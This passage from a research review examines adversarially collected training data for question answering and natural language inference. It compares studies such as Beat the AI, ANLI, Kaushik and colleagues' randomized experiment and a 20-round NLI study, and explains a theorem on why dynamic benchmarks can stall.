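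The benefit of adversarially collected data also depends on which model is trained on it. BiDAF did worse after training on questions written against it than after training on SQuAD. Its score was 11.6% rather than 15.7% on new questions of the same kind, and 20.9% rather than 54.3% on SQuAD itself.

Adversarial training appears to lower RoBERTa's score on SQuAD, from 82.8% to 72.1%. Bartolo and colleagues examined 100 questions from each dataset and found one likely reason. The passage states the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. A model trained only on adversarial questions therefore gets few examples of the easy questions that make up most of SQuAD.

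Adding ordinary questions removed the decline. When the researchers combined the full SQuAD training set, about 88,000 questions, with any one of the adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored between 86.5% and 86.7% on SQuAD, compared with 86.3% when trained on SQuAD alone. It also kept its gains on adversarial questions. On those written against RoBERTa, F1 rose from 26.7% with SQuAD alone to 45.9% with the matching adversarial set added. In these mixtures, the questions written against RoBERTa also became the most useful of the three sets for every adversarial test. Bartolo and colleagues suggested that a model may overfit to particular adversarial examples when trained on nothing else, and that ordinary questions prevent this. They tested the mixtures only on SQuAD and their own adversarial questions, so their results don't show whether the mixtures also help with real search queries.

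*Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses NLI to judge whether a chatbot's answer matches a reference answer. It relies on a general-purpose classifier trained on a mixture of this kind, with 33 datasets that include ANLI, MNLI and FEVER.

### Was DROP an independent test?

The large gains on DROP may not show that adversarial training carries over to someone else's dataset, because DROP was itself collected adversarially. In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) let workers submit only questions that BiDAF could not answer. They picked BiDAF because it was the easiest model to run as a server, although it was no longer state of the art. They also chose passages full of numbers, such as summaries of American football games, and showed workers examples of questions that involve arithmetic, counting and comparison.

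One DROP passage describes a young king, Charles, who sailed to Castile in 1517 and travelled to Barcelona, in Aragon, the following year. Asked "Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona?", BiDAF answered "Aragon". In the samples that Bartolo and colleagues examined, comparisons like this made up 60% of DROP questions and 11% of their own questions written against BiDAF, but only 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa. BiDAF is probably bad at comparisons, and people writing questions against it in both projects took advantage of that. This may be why models trained on the BiDAF set did best on DROP.

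A shared target can't explain the whole gain, since questions written against BERT and RoBERTa also raised the DROP score by 12 to 13 points. All three sets contain fewer questions that a model can answer by matching words, which may explain the gains. Still, the gains on DROP are better evidence of transfer between adversarial datasets than of better reading in general. NaturalQuestions is a more independent test, and results on it were mixed.

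### How much of the effect belongs to one trained copy?

The model that writers attacked scores zero on the resulting test set by design, so any later improvement can look larger than it is. *Beat the AI* measured this effect by training new copies of BERT with different random seeds. The new copies gave exactly correct answers to 19.7% of the development questions that the original copy had failed. About a fifth of those questions therefore depended on a quirk of one trained copy rather than a weakness that BERT always has after training on SQuAD. The share that depends on chance could be higher, since different copies may answer different questions correctly.

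These figures change how the training gains look:

| Exact matches on the model's own adversarial test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original copy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New copies, same SQuAD data | 18.9% | 16.1% |
| Trained on 10,000 questions written against that model | 37.4% | 30.2% |

About half of the rise from zero required no adversarial data. The other half is a real gain, and the models achieved it with far fewer training questions than SQuAD contains. New copies still missed about four-fifths of the questions, so most of the difficulty was not accidental.

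The same caution applies to ANLI's first round, where BERT went from 0% to 44.2%. The 0% is the score of the one copy that writers had attacked. Nie and colleagues didn't report a fresh copy's score, but with three labels to choose from, it would surely get some of the examples right. In the later rounds, writers faced several copies of RoBERTa, which still scored only about 20% on the resulting tests. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that writers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models. That is plausible, although each copy had necessarily failed the examples it answered during collection.

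### Other differences from ordinary data

Both studies compared new adversarial data with older datasets that other people had written under other conditions. Neither had a control group of writers who worked under the same conditions but were not trying to fool a model, so neither could isolate the effect of adversarial collection.

The texts differ most for ANLI. According to Williams and colleagues, premises average 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MNLI. ANLI's first-round contexts are Wikipedia passages of several sentences, between 250 and 600 characters long. Nie and colleagues chose longer contexts because they expected them to lead to harder examples. Wikipedia articles also tend to open with dates, and writers used them. Numbers appear in 30% of first-round hypotheses, compared with 4% in SNLI and 8% in MNLI's familiar genres. A model trained on ANLI therefore gets practice with long passages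 and numbers, but it might have got the same practice from non-adversarial writing about the same passages.

Longer texts can lower hypothesis-only accuracy even without a model in the loop. Bowman and colleagues had writers produce ordinary NLI examples from single Wikipedia sentences and from whole paragraphs. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 57.9% on the sentence-based examples and 48.3% on the paragraph-based ones. ANLI's hypothesis-only scores are also low, and this could be partly due to its longer contexts.

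ANLI's writers also had repeated tries, live feedback and a bonus for success, while writers for SNLI and MNLI wrote each hypothesis and moved on. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that their writers had better incentives to do a good job. Paying people extra for careful or unusual examples might have produced some of the same improvement without a model in the loop.

Bartolo and colleagues avoided the first of these problems, but not the second, by using SQuAD's passages and basing their instructions on SQuAD's. Their workers, who had passed a screening test, spent two to three times as long on a task as Rajpurkar and colleagues had suggested for SQuAD. They earned the equivalent of $10 to $13 an hour, compared with $9 for SQuAD's workers. Both groups were encouraged to write hard questions, but only the *Beat the AI* workers had to keep trying until a question was hard enough. The extra time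 and the screening may explain some of the difference between the datasets.

The projects were also about three years apart, and the pool of online workers may have changed. Researchers can reduce such differences by collecting new ordinary data. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) repeated SQuAD's original procedure with nearly the same website and instructions, and raised the pay to $9.60 an hour to account for inflation. Workers writing ordinary questions about the same passages at the same time as the adversarial group would have made a much better comparison. Kaushik and colleagues later went further and randomly assigned workers to write with or without a model.

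## Does adversarial data beat ordinary data in a randomized comparison?

Two experiments from 2021 randomly assigned question writers to work with or without a model to fool, and their results conflict. In the larger one, by Kaushik and colleagues, models trained on adversarial questions did better on other adversarial tests but usually worse on tests from elsewhere. In the smaller one, *Models in the Loop* by Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, models trained on adversarial questions did better on both kinds of test. The experiments differ in how carefully they checked the questions, what they paid bonuses for and how hard the target model was to fool.

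### How the larger experiment worked

Kaushik and colleagues recruited 741 question writers on Mechanical Turk and randomly split them into three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and followed nearly identical instructions. Writers composed five questions per passage and marked the answers. Each group produced about 50,000 questions, and the project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

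Unlike in ANLI and *Beat the AI*, the adversarial and ordinary writers came from the same pool, worked in the same period and read the same passages.

The groups were not paid the same, however. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, about $15 an hour. Writers in the two adversarial groups also earned $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. Writers of ordinary questions had neither the model nor the bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the model's answers from the effect of the money.

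Writers could also earn the bonus without anyone confirming that their question was sound. A separate group of workers checked about 20% of the questions, and most of those that earned a bonus were never checked. The researchers threw out all of a writer's work if at least 20% of their checked questions were wrong.

Both target models had trained on 23,100 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real Google queries. On held-out questions of the same kind, BERT gave exactly the right answer 73% of the time and ELECTRA 74%.

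### Three matched training sets

To compare like with like, the researchers built three training sets from the same passages. They took every passage on which at least one question had fooled BERT and counted the questions that had. If three of the five had succeeded, each training set received three questions about that passage:

- The fooling-only set received the three questions that had fooled BERT.
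- The random adversarial set received any three of the five that the adversarial writer had composed.
- The ordinary set received any three of the five that a writer without a model had composed.

Each set had 11,330 training questions. The same procedure for ELECTRA gave three sets of 14,556 questions each. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on every set.

Comparing the fooling-only set with the random adversarial set should show whether it matters that an attempt succeeded, or only that the writer was trying. But the random set over-represents questions that fooled BERT, because it draws only on passages where BERT had failed and takes more questions from those where BERT had failed most. Questions that fooled BERT make up roughly 27% of everything the group writing against BERT produced, but the fooling-only training set's average of 3.3 questions per passage implies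 that they make up about two-thirds of the random set. The two adversarial sets differ in only about a third of their questions, and neither is a typical sample of what people write when they try to fool a model.

The ordinary questions were also nearly as hard for BERT as the adversarial ones. Before any new training, BERT answered 29.6% of the random adversarial test questions exactly right and 32.5% of the ordinary ones. Both scores are low partly because BERT had already failed on these passages. Still, the small difference suggests that a typical adversarial writer produced only slightly harder questions than someone who had never seen the model.

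### Results on tests from other sources

The researchers tested the trained models on adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and on twelve datasets that a 2019 competition called MRQA had brought together. The twelve cover trivia, news, biomedical papers, school textbooks and exams, among other things, and include SQuAD and NaturalQuestions. These are exact-match scores for the sets built around BERT, with averages calculated from the published results:

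| Test | BERT, fooling-only | BERT, random adversarial | BERT, ordinary | RoBERTa, fooling-only | RoBERTa, random adversarial | RoBERTa, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| *Beat the AI*, written against BiDAF | 25.1 | 29.6 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
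| NewsQA | 22.7 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| DROP | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Average of the twelve MRQA datasets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Models trained on adversarial data usually scored higher on adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary data. RoBERTa gained about nine points on the questions written against it. The advantage was smaller for BERT, and it disappeared on the questions written against BiDAF.

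Training on ordinary data usually gave better results on the MRQA datasets. Kaushik and colleagues report that it was significantly better for BERT on nine of the twelve, with leads of more than ten points on six, though their table of scores shows seven leads of that size. All of those large leads were against the fooling-only set. Against the random adversarial set, the ordinary set's lead for BERT was never more than five points and averaged three. For RoBERTa, it averaged just over one. It is therefore fair to say that adversarial data is worse when the questions are selected because they fooled a model, but the difference is modest for the broader adversarial set.

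DROP is the main exception. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on it after training on random adversarial questions and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. ELECTRA also did better on DROP with adversarial data, but BERT did not. This fits the general pattern, since DROP is an adversarial dataset. Without DROP, the ordinary set's average lead over the random adversarial set for RoBERTa doubles to 2.6 points.

The sets built around ELECTRA showed the same pattern more weakly. RoBERTa averaged 43.4 on the MRQA datasets after training on fooling-only questions, 45.0 after training on random adversarial ones and 45.6 after training on ordinary ones. When ELECTRA was trained instead, the three averages were within a point of each other.

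BERT averaged 33.2 after training on the 11,330 ordinary questions matched to the BERT experiment, but only 17.2 after training on the 14,556 matched to the ELECTRA experiment. People wrote both sets under the same instructions, and the larger one should have helped more. The reason for the gap isn't clear, so comparisons between sets within one experiment are probably safer than comparisons across the two.

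### Adding the original training data

Few people would train a question-answering system on adversarial questions alone if they had other data. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also added each new set to the 23,100 NaturalQuestions examples that the target models had trained on. These are the average exact-match scores on the twelve MRQA datasets, again for the sets built around BERT:

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
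|---|---|---|
| Original data alone | 20.2 | 46.6 |
| Original data plus fooling-only questions | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| Original data plus random adversarial questions | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| Original data plus ordinary questions | 35.4 | 47.7 |

The original data narrowed the gap between random adversarial and ordinary questions, to less than a point for RoBERTa, but didn't reverse it. Adding the fooling-only questions, however, lowered RoBERTa's score by more than four points. A team that added only the adversarial questions that fooled the model to its existing data could thus have ended up with a less accurate model on most of these tests.

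Adversarial data mostly kept its advantage on adversarial tests. RoBERTa trained on the original data alone scored 15.7 on the *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa. Adding ordinary questions barely changed the score (16.1), while adding random adversarial questions raised it to 24.6. If a system's users will behave like adversaries, that gain may be worth a small loss elsewhere.

All these comparisons use equal numbers of questions rather than equal budgets. A question that fooled the model earned its writer a bonus equal to the base pay. If about 27% of the questions written against BERT earned the bonus, that group's questions cost about 27% more than ordinary ones, not counting any extra time or checking. The same money could have bought a larger set of ordinary questions.

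### Why were the fooling questions worse?

BERT and RoBERTa both scored higher on all twelve MRQA datasets after training on the random adversarial set than after training on the fooling-only set. BERT did better with the random set even on one held-out set of fooling questions, answering 37.7% correctly versus 34.4%, but RoBERTa did slightly worse, at 48.0% versus 49.2%. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that the process of writing adversarially explains their results better than success in fooling the model.

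Faulty questions may be a simpler explanation. A question with a wrong or missing answer will almost always count as a model error, so faulty questions are concentrated among those that seem to fool the model. Suppose 10% of the questions written against BERT were faulty and BERT "failed" all of them. Since only about 27% of the questions fooled BERT, more than a third of the fooling-only set would be faulty. The random adversarial set, two-thirds of which had fooled BERT, would be about a quarter faulty. An ordinary set with the same underlying fault rate would stay at 10%. These differences would put the three sets in the order seen in the results.

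The 10% is only an illustration, as the true rate is unknown. But a substantial rate is plausible, because writers earned the bonus whether or not their question made sense. One of the fooling questions printed in the paper is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which is two questions, so a single span can hardly answer it. About half of ANLI's apparent errors failed the check, which also supports this explanation. The advantage that Nie and colleagues found for verified errors doesn't directly contradict Kaushik and colleagues, because the test also consisted of verified errors.

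The fooling-only set also lacks easy questions, which could produce the same ranking even if every answer were correct. In *Beat the AI*, mixing in ordinary questions fixed this problem, and the questions BERT could answer, a third of the random set, may have had a similar effect. But faulty answers better explain why adding fooling-only questions to 23,100 original ones hurt RoBERTa, because the original data already contained plenty of easy questions.

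Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking every question in the fooling-only set and retraining on the sound ones. If the gap with the random set closed, that would mean bad labels had caused it. Kaushik and colleagues did not report such a test.

### A smaller experiment with the opposite result

Bartolo and colleagues collected 2,000 validated questions in each of twenty settings, and again assigned writers at random. In eighteen settings, writers received suggested questions or answers from a helper model. Writers in the other two had no helper. One group wrote ordinary questions, and the other tried to fool ELECTRA. Base pay was equal, and three other people checked every question.

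This version of ELECTRA was much harder to fool. It had trained on SQuAD, on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and on additional adversarial questions generated by a model, and it was then the best question-answering model on Dynabench. The researchers trained fresh copies of ELECTRA on each set of 2,000 questions, with these results:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per question | 57.2 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
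| Verified error rate | 0.63% | 1.86% |
| F1 on SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| F1 on *Beat the AI*, written against BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| F1 on *Beat the AI*, written against BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| F1 on *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Average F1 on the twelve MRQA datasets | 52.0 | 58.8 |

Adversarial data was ahead on all twelve MRQA datasets, although its lead on SQuAD was only 0.1 points. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each set reduced the average lead from 6.8 points to 4.0 and put the adversarial set slightly ahead on the SQuAD development set too.

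The lead varied widely between datasets. It was 20 points on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions paired with web search results, and 15 on DROP, but averaged 4.7 on the other ten. Across the twenty settings, SearchQA scores ranged from 16.5, for the ordinary set without a helper, to 37.4, for a setting with no adversarial target. The paper gives one score per setting, with no spread between repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the SearchQA gap, but it is unlikely to explain a lead on every dataset.

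Only 1.86% of the adversarial questions fooled the target, so a set of 2,000 would contain about 37 successes, compared with about 13 in the ordinary set. Those 24 extra successes can hardly account for a lead of almost seven points. The benefit must have come mainly from the failed attempts, perhaps because people trying to beat the model wrote more varied or careful questions. This fits Kaushik and colleagues' view that trying to fool the model matters more than succeeding.

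### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments included ELECTRA among the models they trained and used the MRQA datasets as tests, so the disagreement probably comes from the training data. The main differences were these:

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Bartolo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions per set | 11,330 or 14,556 | 2,000 |
| Questions checked | About 20% | All, by three people |
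| Bonus paid for | Any question the model got wrong | Confirmed errors only |
| Target model trained on | Ordinary questions | Ordinary and adversarial questions |
| Questions that fooled the target | About 27% for BERT and 35% for ELECTRA, mostly unchecked | 1.86%, all checked |
| Adversarial questions kept for training | Only from passages where the target had failed | From any passage |
| Passage length | 100 words | 100 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words) |

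The checks and the bonus rule seem the most likely cause. Bartolo and colleagues paid no bonus for faulty questions and removed the ones checkers caught, while Kaushik and colleagues rewarded faulty questions and then selected passages in a way that concentrated them. This is an inference, because neither team varied the amount of checking while holding the rest constant.

Training set size may matter as well. Bartolo and colleagues noted that their sets were small and that adversarial data seems to help most when data is scarce, probably because it is more varied. If so, the advantage could shrink or vanish at 11,000 questions, even with clean labels. Longer passages may also have given adversarial writers more to ask about. A 100-word introduction covers little, so someone looking for a question that a model will miss may quickly end up with an awkward one.

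Neither experiment had a group that earned a bonus for good questions without seeing a model, so better incentives alone might work as well as adversarial collection. The missing comparison is especially interesting for Bartolo and colleagues' result, because their writers almost never fooled the model yet produced better training data.

### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have randomly assigned people to write adversarial or ordinary examples and then trained a large language model on the results. The randomized evidence comes from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, models released between 2018 and 2020. The gap between random adversarial and ordinary questions was smaller for RoBERTa than for the weaker BERT, but two models are too few to establish a trend, let alone extend it to models trained on far more text. Several later studies make similar comparisons but don't settle the question.

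Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected about 11,000 German examples in four rounds to improve a hate speech classifier. People wrote freely in the first round, checked translated English examples in the second, checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hateful in the third, and edited earlier examples to reverse the label in the fourth. The researchers then added 800 examples from each round separately to the same starting data. Rounds in which people wrote the examples by hand helped more, and a mixture of all four rounds gave the most consistent gains.

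No group wrote ordinary examples, so we can't tell whether 800 of those would have done as well. The rounds also differed in their labels. Because 98.5% of the newspaper sentences were not hate speech, adding them alone lowered the classifier's accuracy on direct threats by 27 percentage points.

In *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) kept the training set the same size and varied the share of "human-adversarial" examples. These are pairs of nearly identical texts with different labels, such as a restaurant review in which the lasagne is "awesome" and a copy in which it is "under cooked". No model takes part in collecting them, so this isn't adversarial collection in the usual sense, but the study is useful because it examines how much of a training set should consist of difficult cases.

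They found that a share of 10% to 30% generally helped, while larger shares brought no further gain or did harm. In one experiment, they trained BERT on 500 film reviews and tested it on tweets. Accuracy rose from 70.2% with no such pairs to 77.0% at a 10% share, then fell to 67.9% at 90%. On a test made of similarly edited film reviews, accuracy kept rising, from 79.9% to 86.3% to 91.3%. The results on tweets varied a lot between runs, and RoBERTa followed the pattern less closely. Even so, the contrast resembles what Kaushik and colleagues saw when adding difficult examples kept improving performance on a test of the same kind after it had stopped helping elsewhere.

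A comparison from robotics produced a much larger effect. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Collection*, recorded people using a remote-controlled robot arm to pick up fruit and put it on a plate. In the adversarial version, a second person moved the fruit or changed the instruction partway through. The researchers used the recordings to fine-tune a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The two datasets had similar numbers of video frames (96,000 adversarial and 90,000 ordinary), and each took a little over an hour to collect and label. At the most difficult table height, the robot succeeded 72% of the time after training on the adversarial recordings and 13% after training on the ordinary ones.

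The second person was disturbing a human operator, not looking for a model's errors, so the result provides little evidence about fooling a model. Table height also varied only in the adversarial recordings, so raising and lowering the table during ordinary recording might have achieved much of the improvement.

The closest later comparison is the NLI experiment by Wallace and colleagues, who suspected that Kaushik and colleagues had seen no general benefit because they ran only one round. Wallace's team collected adversarial and ordinary data in parallel over many rounds and had people verify every label. They then tested the models on examples that experts had written without a model. Ordinary data was better for the first four rounds, but adversarial data was better by the twentieth.

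## Do the benefits grow over many rounds, or stall?

Wallace and colleagues ran adversarial collection for 20 rounds, far more than earlier projects. Models trained on ordinary data did better at first, but by the end, those trained on dynamic adversarial data made 26% fewer errors. Soon afterwards, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that progress can stall after only three rounds. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes writers have much more power than real writers do, and it predicts a stall at error rates far lower than any the experiment reached.

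### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Running a project as large as ANLI for 20 rounds would take years, so Wallace's team limited the premises to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books. Their subjects include the family of the scientist Michael Faraday, a battle between Napoleon and the Austrians, and a badly made squirrel cage. With hundreds of hypotheses about each paragraph, a model could improve quickly from one round to the next. The team hoped this would imitate a much larger project running for years.

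Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in three separate groups:

- One group wrote ordinary examples with no model present.
- A second group tried to fool a static model, a copy of RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER that stayed the same throughout.
- A third group tried to fool a dynamic model. It started as the same copy of RoBERTa, but after each round the researchers retrained it on everything this group had written so far.

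Each worker received one paragraph and wrote ten hypotheses about it. The task used only two labels, "true" and "not definitely true", because people often disagree about whether a hypothesis is neutral or a contradiction. Workers in the two adversarial groups saw the model's answer after each hypothesis. They earned a bonus if the model was wrong and other people confirmed the label. The three groups worked in parallel at the same time of day, but the researchers do not report assigning workers to groups at random.

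Three other people labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept the hypothesis if all three agreed. Otherwise, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept it if four of the five chose the same label.

| | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 115 | 104 | 121 |
| Hypotheses written | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Hypotheses kept | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
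| Share kept | 70% | 65% | 63% |

The pressure to fool a model can lead workers to write harder hypotheses, as two examples from the last round show. Both are based on a paragraph about Michael Faraday that includes his mother's name and the fact that his father was the third of ten children. A worker in the ordinary group wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". Checking that takes little more than finding her name. A worker facing the dynamic model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", and the model got it wrong.

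Workers fooled the static model at a roughly constant rate over the 20 rounds, while the dynamic model became harder to fool. This is better evidence of improvement than the falling error rates in ANLI, because here the paragraphs and the procedure stayed the same. The steady rate against the static model also suggests that workers in general were not getting better or worse at the task.

### Accuracy, cost and transfer to another model

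To compare the three datasets, the researchers needed test examples that nobody had written to fool a model. Three of the researchers wrote 680 hypotheses about the ten paragraphs, and five other researchers with NLI experience wrote another 320. Fifteen crowdworkers then labelled each hypothesis, and the team removed the 21 for which nine or fewer chose the intended label. On the remaining 979, individual crowdworkers were right 93.2% of the time.

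RoBERTa reached 84.4% accuracy after training on all 20 rounds of dynamic data. It made 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the ordinary model. The model trained on static adversarial data scored in between, and the differences between all three were statistically significant. The dynamic model did best even though it had the fewest verified training examples, about 10% fewer than the ordinary one.

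Ordinary data raised accuracy quickly at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Adversarial data raised it more slowly at first but kept helping for longer. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied and difficult examples is hard for a model to learn from, while a large one covers more of what the task requires. The adversarial hypotheses were more varied and more complex on average. Retraining probably explains why the dynamic group did better than the static one. A writer who finds a trick that works on a static model can use it for 20 rounds, but a dynamic model is likely to learn it by the next round.

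An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check, so the money for 20 ordinary rounds would pay for about ten dynamic ones. The researchers still considered dynamic collection better value, since ordinary data had stopped helping much. On a small budget, however, ordinary data was clearly the better choice, because in the first four rounds it was both cheaper and more useful.

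What counts as "small" in another project is unclear, because it could depend on the total number of examples or on the number per premise. Four rounds produced roughly 1,400 to 1,500 verified examples per group, or about 150 per paragraph. If the total matters, most adversarial datasets are already large enough to benefit. But if adversarial data overtakes ordinary data only when a model has seen each premise about 150 times, a normal dataset with thousands of premises might never have enough examples per premise. SNLI's crowdworkers, for example, wrote only three hypotheses per caption.

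Part of the advantage carried over to a different model. The researchers trained ALBERT, another pretrained language model, on the same three public datasets as RoBERTa and then on each group's hypotheses. Its accuracy on the expert test was 69.1% before training on the new data. It rose to 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static adversarial data and 85.8% with dynamic data.

The order is the same for ALBERT as for RoBERTa, but dynamic data's lead over ordinary data shrank from about 5.5 points to 2.7. Some of the dynamic data's value was apparently specific to RoBERTa, the model the workers had been trying to fool. The choice of model also mattered almost as much as the choice of data. With ordinary data, ALBERT scored about four points higher than RoBERTa, close to RoBERTa's best result with dynamic data.

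### No gain on other premises

The expert test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data. Wallace and colleagues also tested the final RoBERTa models on HANS, which contains the word-overlap cases described earlier, and on the part of MNLI with genres absent from MNLI's training data. All three models scored about the same on these tests as the RoBERTa model they had started from. In these experiments, adversarial data helped with new hypotheses about familiar paragraphs, but not with new premises.

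One explanation is that the models learned more about the paragraphs than about inference. After hundreds of hypotheses about the Faradays, a model may have picked up how large the family was without getting better at inferring such facts from a new text. Another is that 7,000 examples about ten paragraphs are too few to change a model that has already learned from about a million NLI examples. The results on HANS and MNLI fit both explanations. Ordinary data didn't improve these scores either, so the tests may have been unable to show a difference between the groups.

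### Does this answer the single-round objection?

Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data usually helps only on adversarial tests. The expert test provides partial evidence against this, because it was not written against a model and adversarial training data still gave the best results on it.

The test may have slightly favoured adversarial data, though. Its writers meant it to be challenging and loosely based its range of examples on a classification that other researchers had developed to analyse ANLI, an adversarial dataset. Three of the people running the study also wrote two-thirds of the test. The same pattern appeared on a second test that pooled held-out examples from all three groups, but two of those groups were adversarial.

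The more important part of the objection is about questions from other sources, like those in the twelve MRQA datasets. The closest equivalents in the 20-round experiment are HANS and MNLI, where adversarial data made no difference. So the experiment weakens the claim that adversarial data helps only against adversaries, but it doesn't show that more rounds improve results on data from other sources.

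The static-model group also gives a reason to doubt that the number of rounds explains the earlier result. Its model never changed, so the group in effect did one very long round of adversarial collection. It had about 7,100 examples, fewer than the 11,330 in the smaller of Kaushik's two adversarial experiments, yet its data also beat ordinary data on the expert test. Careful checking is again a likely reason, since Wallace's team discarded more than a third of the adversarial examples. Using familiar paragraphs may also have helped.

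Shorter projects suggest that later rounds add less than earlier ones. Goldzycher and colleagues measured their German hate speech classifier after each of four rounds. Its F1 score rose by 18 to 20 points on both their own adversarial test and HateCheck, a suite of short examples designed to expose specific weaknesses, with more of the gain coming from the earlier rounds. On text from the web, the score fell slightly once they added the second round's data. In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95% over four rounds in English. Neither project collected ordinary data for comparison, so the slowdown may not be specific to adversarial collection.

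### A mathematical model of the process

Shirali and colleagues asked whether alternating between collecting errors and training new models must keep producing improvements. They made the problem as easy as they could. In their basic model, data is unlimited, every label is correct, some perfect classifier exists, and annotators can find all of a model's errors. The process works like this:

1. *D* is the distribution of all the cases that matter, and *D*₀ is the ordinary data that the process starts with.
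2. In each round, developers train a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current data. For example, ε is 5% if they can reach 95% accuracy.
3. Annotators return the cases in *D* that this classifier gets wrong, in proportion to how common they are.
4. The data for the next round is a mixture of *D*₀ and all the sets of errors found so far. In the simplest version, each has equal weight.
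5. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each case and the majority decides.

The goal is to get the error on *D* well below ε. Even at a 5% error rate, the errors can include important cases, such as the few MNLI examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut.

If developers could train perfectly, so that ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each new classifier would be right about every case that earlier classifiers got wrong, because those cases are in its training data. No two classifiers would be wrong about the same case, so a majority vote among three would always be correct.

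With imperfect training, classifiers can share some errors, but the first three rounds still limit how many. Suppose for now that *D*₀ is the same as *D*:

- The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of all cases.
- Half of the second classifier's data is ordinary and half consists of the first one's errors. Its error on the whole mixture is at most ε, so its error on either half is at most 2ε. It therefore repeats at most a share 2ε of the first one's errors, and the two are both wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all cases.
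- The third classifier's data has three equal parts, so its error on each is at most 3ε. It shares at most 3ε × ε = 3ε² with the first classifier and 3ε × 2ε = 6ε² with the second.

A majority vote among three classifiers is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². If each round's training reaches 99% accuracy, the error is at most 0.11%. At 95% accuracy, it is at most 2.75%. When ε is above about 9%, this bound is no better than the bound for the first classifier alone.

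When the ordinary data differs from the cases that matter, the bound becomes 11ε² + 8ε*d*. Here *d* measures the difference between *D*₀ and *D* as the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the two disagree on *D*₀ and how often they disagree on *D*. If ε is 1% and *d* is 10%, the bound is 0.91%, while the first classifier alone could be wrong on as much as 11% of *D*. Adversarial collection helps this much because the annotators are assumed to find errors anywhere in *D*, including those that ordinary data would miss.

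### Why progress can stop

Shirali and colleagues showed that more rounds may never get the error below ε²/8. This holds for any number of rounds from three upwards and any choice of weights in the mixture or the vote. To prove it, they constructed a sequence of classifiers that all meet the developers' target and share the same blind spot.

Suppose ε is 10% and there are 800 equally common cases. Each classifier is wrong on 20 of them. One of the 20, case X, is the same for every classifier. The other 19 are different for each of the first 20 classifiers.

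| Data | Cases the new classifier gets wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 20 of 800 | 2.5% |
| Errors of any earlier classifier | Case X, 1 of 20 | 5% |

However the developers mix these parts, each new classifier's error on the mixture is at most 5%, within the 10% allowed. Only one classifier makes each of the 19 other errors, so the vote corrects them. But every classifier is wrong about case X, so no vote can correct it. The final error is 1 in 800, or 0.125%, which equals ε²/8.

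Annotators report case X in every round, but it is one of 20 errors they find each time, so it never makes up more than 5% of the training data. Developers who are satisfied with 90% accuracy can keep ignoring it.

Later classifiers can also repeat errors that earlier rounds had corrected. By round 21, the mixture has 21 equal parts, the ordinary data and 20 sets of errors. A new classifier could repeat every error of the first one and still be wrong on only 9.4% of the mixture. Shirali and colleagues describe this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of models to lose earlier skills as they learn new ones. *Hatemoji* (2021), which added three rounds of emoji-based examples to the data from *Learning from the Worst*, guarded against it by choosing models that still did well on earlier rounds. This check would reject the round-21 classifier described above, but it would not detect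 case X, because each of the first 20 classifiers gets 95% of every earlier set right.

The theorem shows that progress can stall, but not that it always does. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, correctly states that progress "can stall after a few iterations". After three rounds, the error is guaranteed to be at most 11ε², which is 88 times the level at which progress may stop for good. When ε is 5%, these two levels are 2.75% and about 0.03%, and the theorem doesn't rule out steady improvement from the first to the second.

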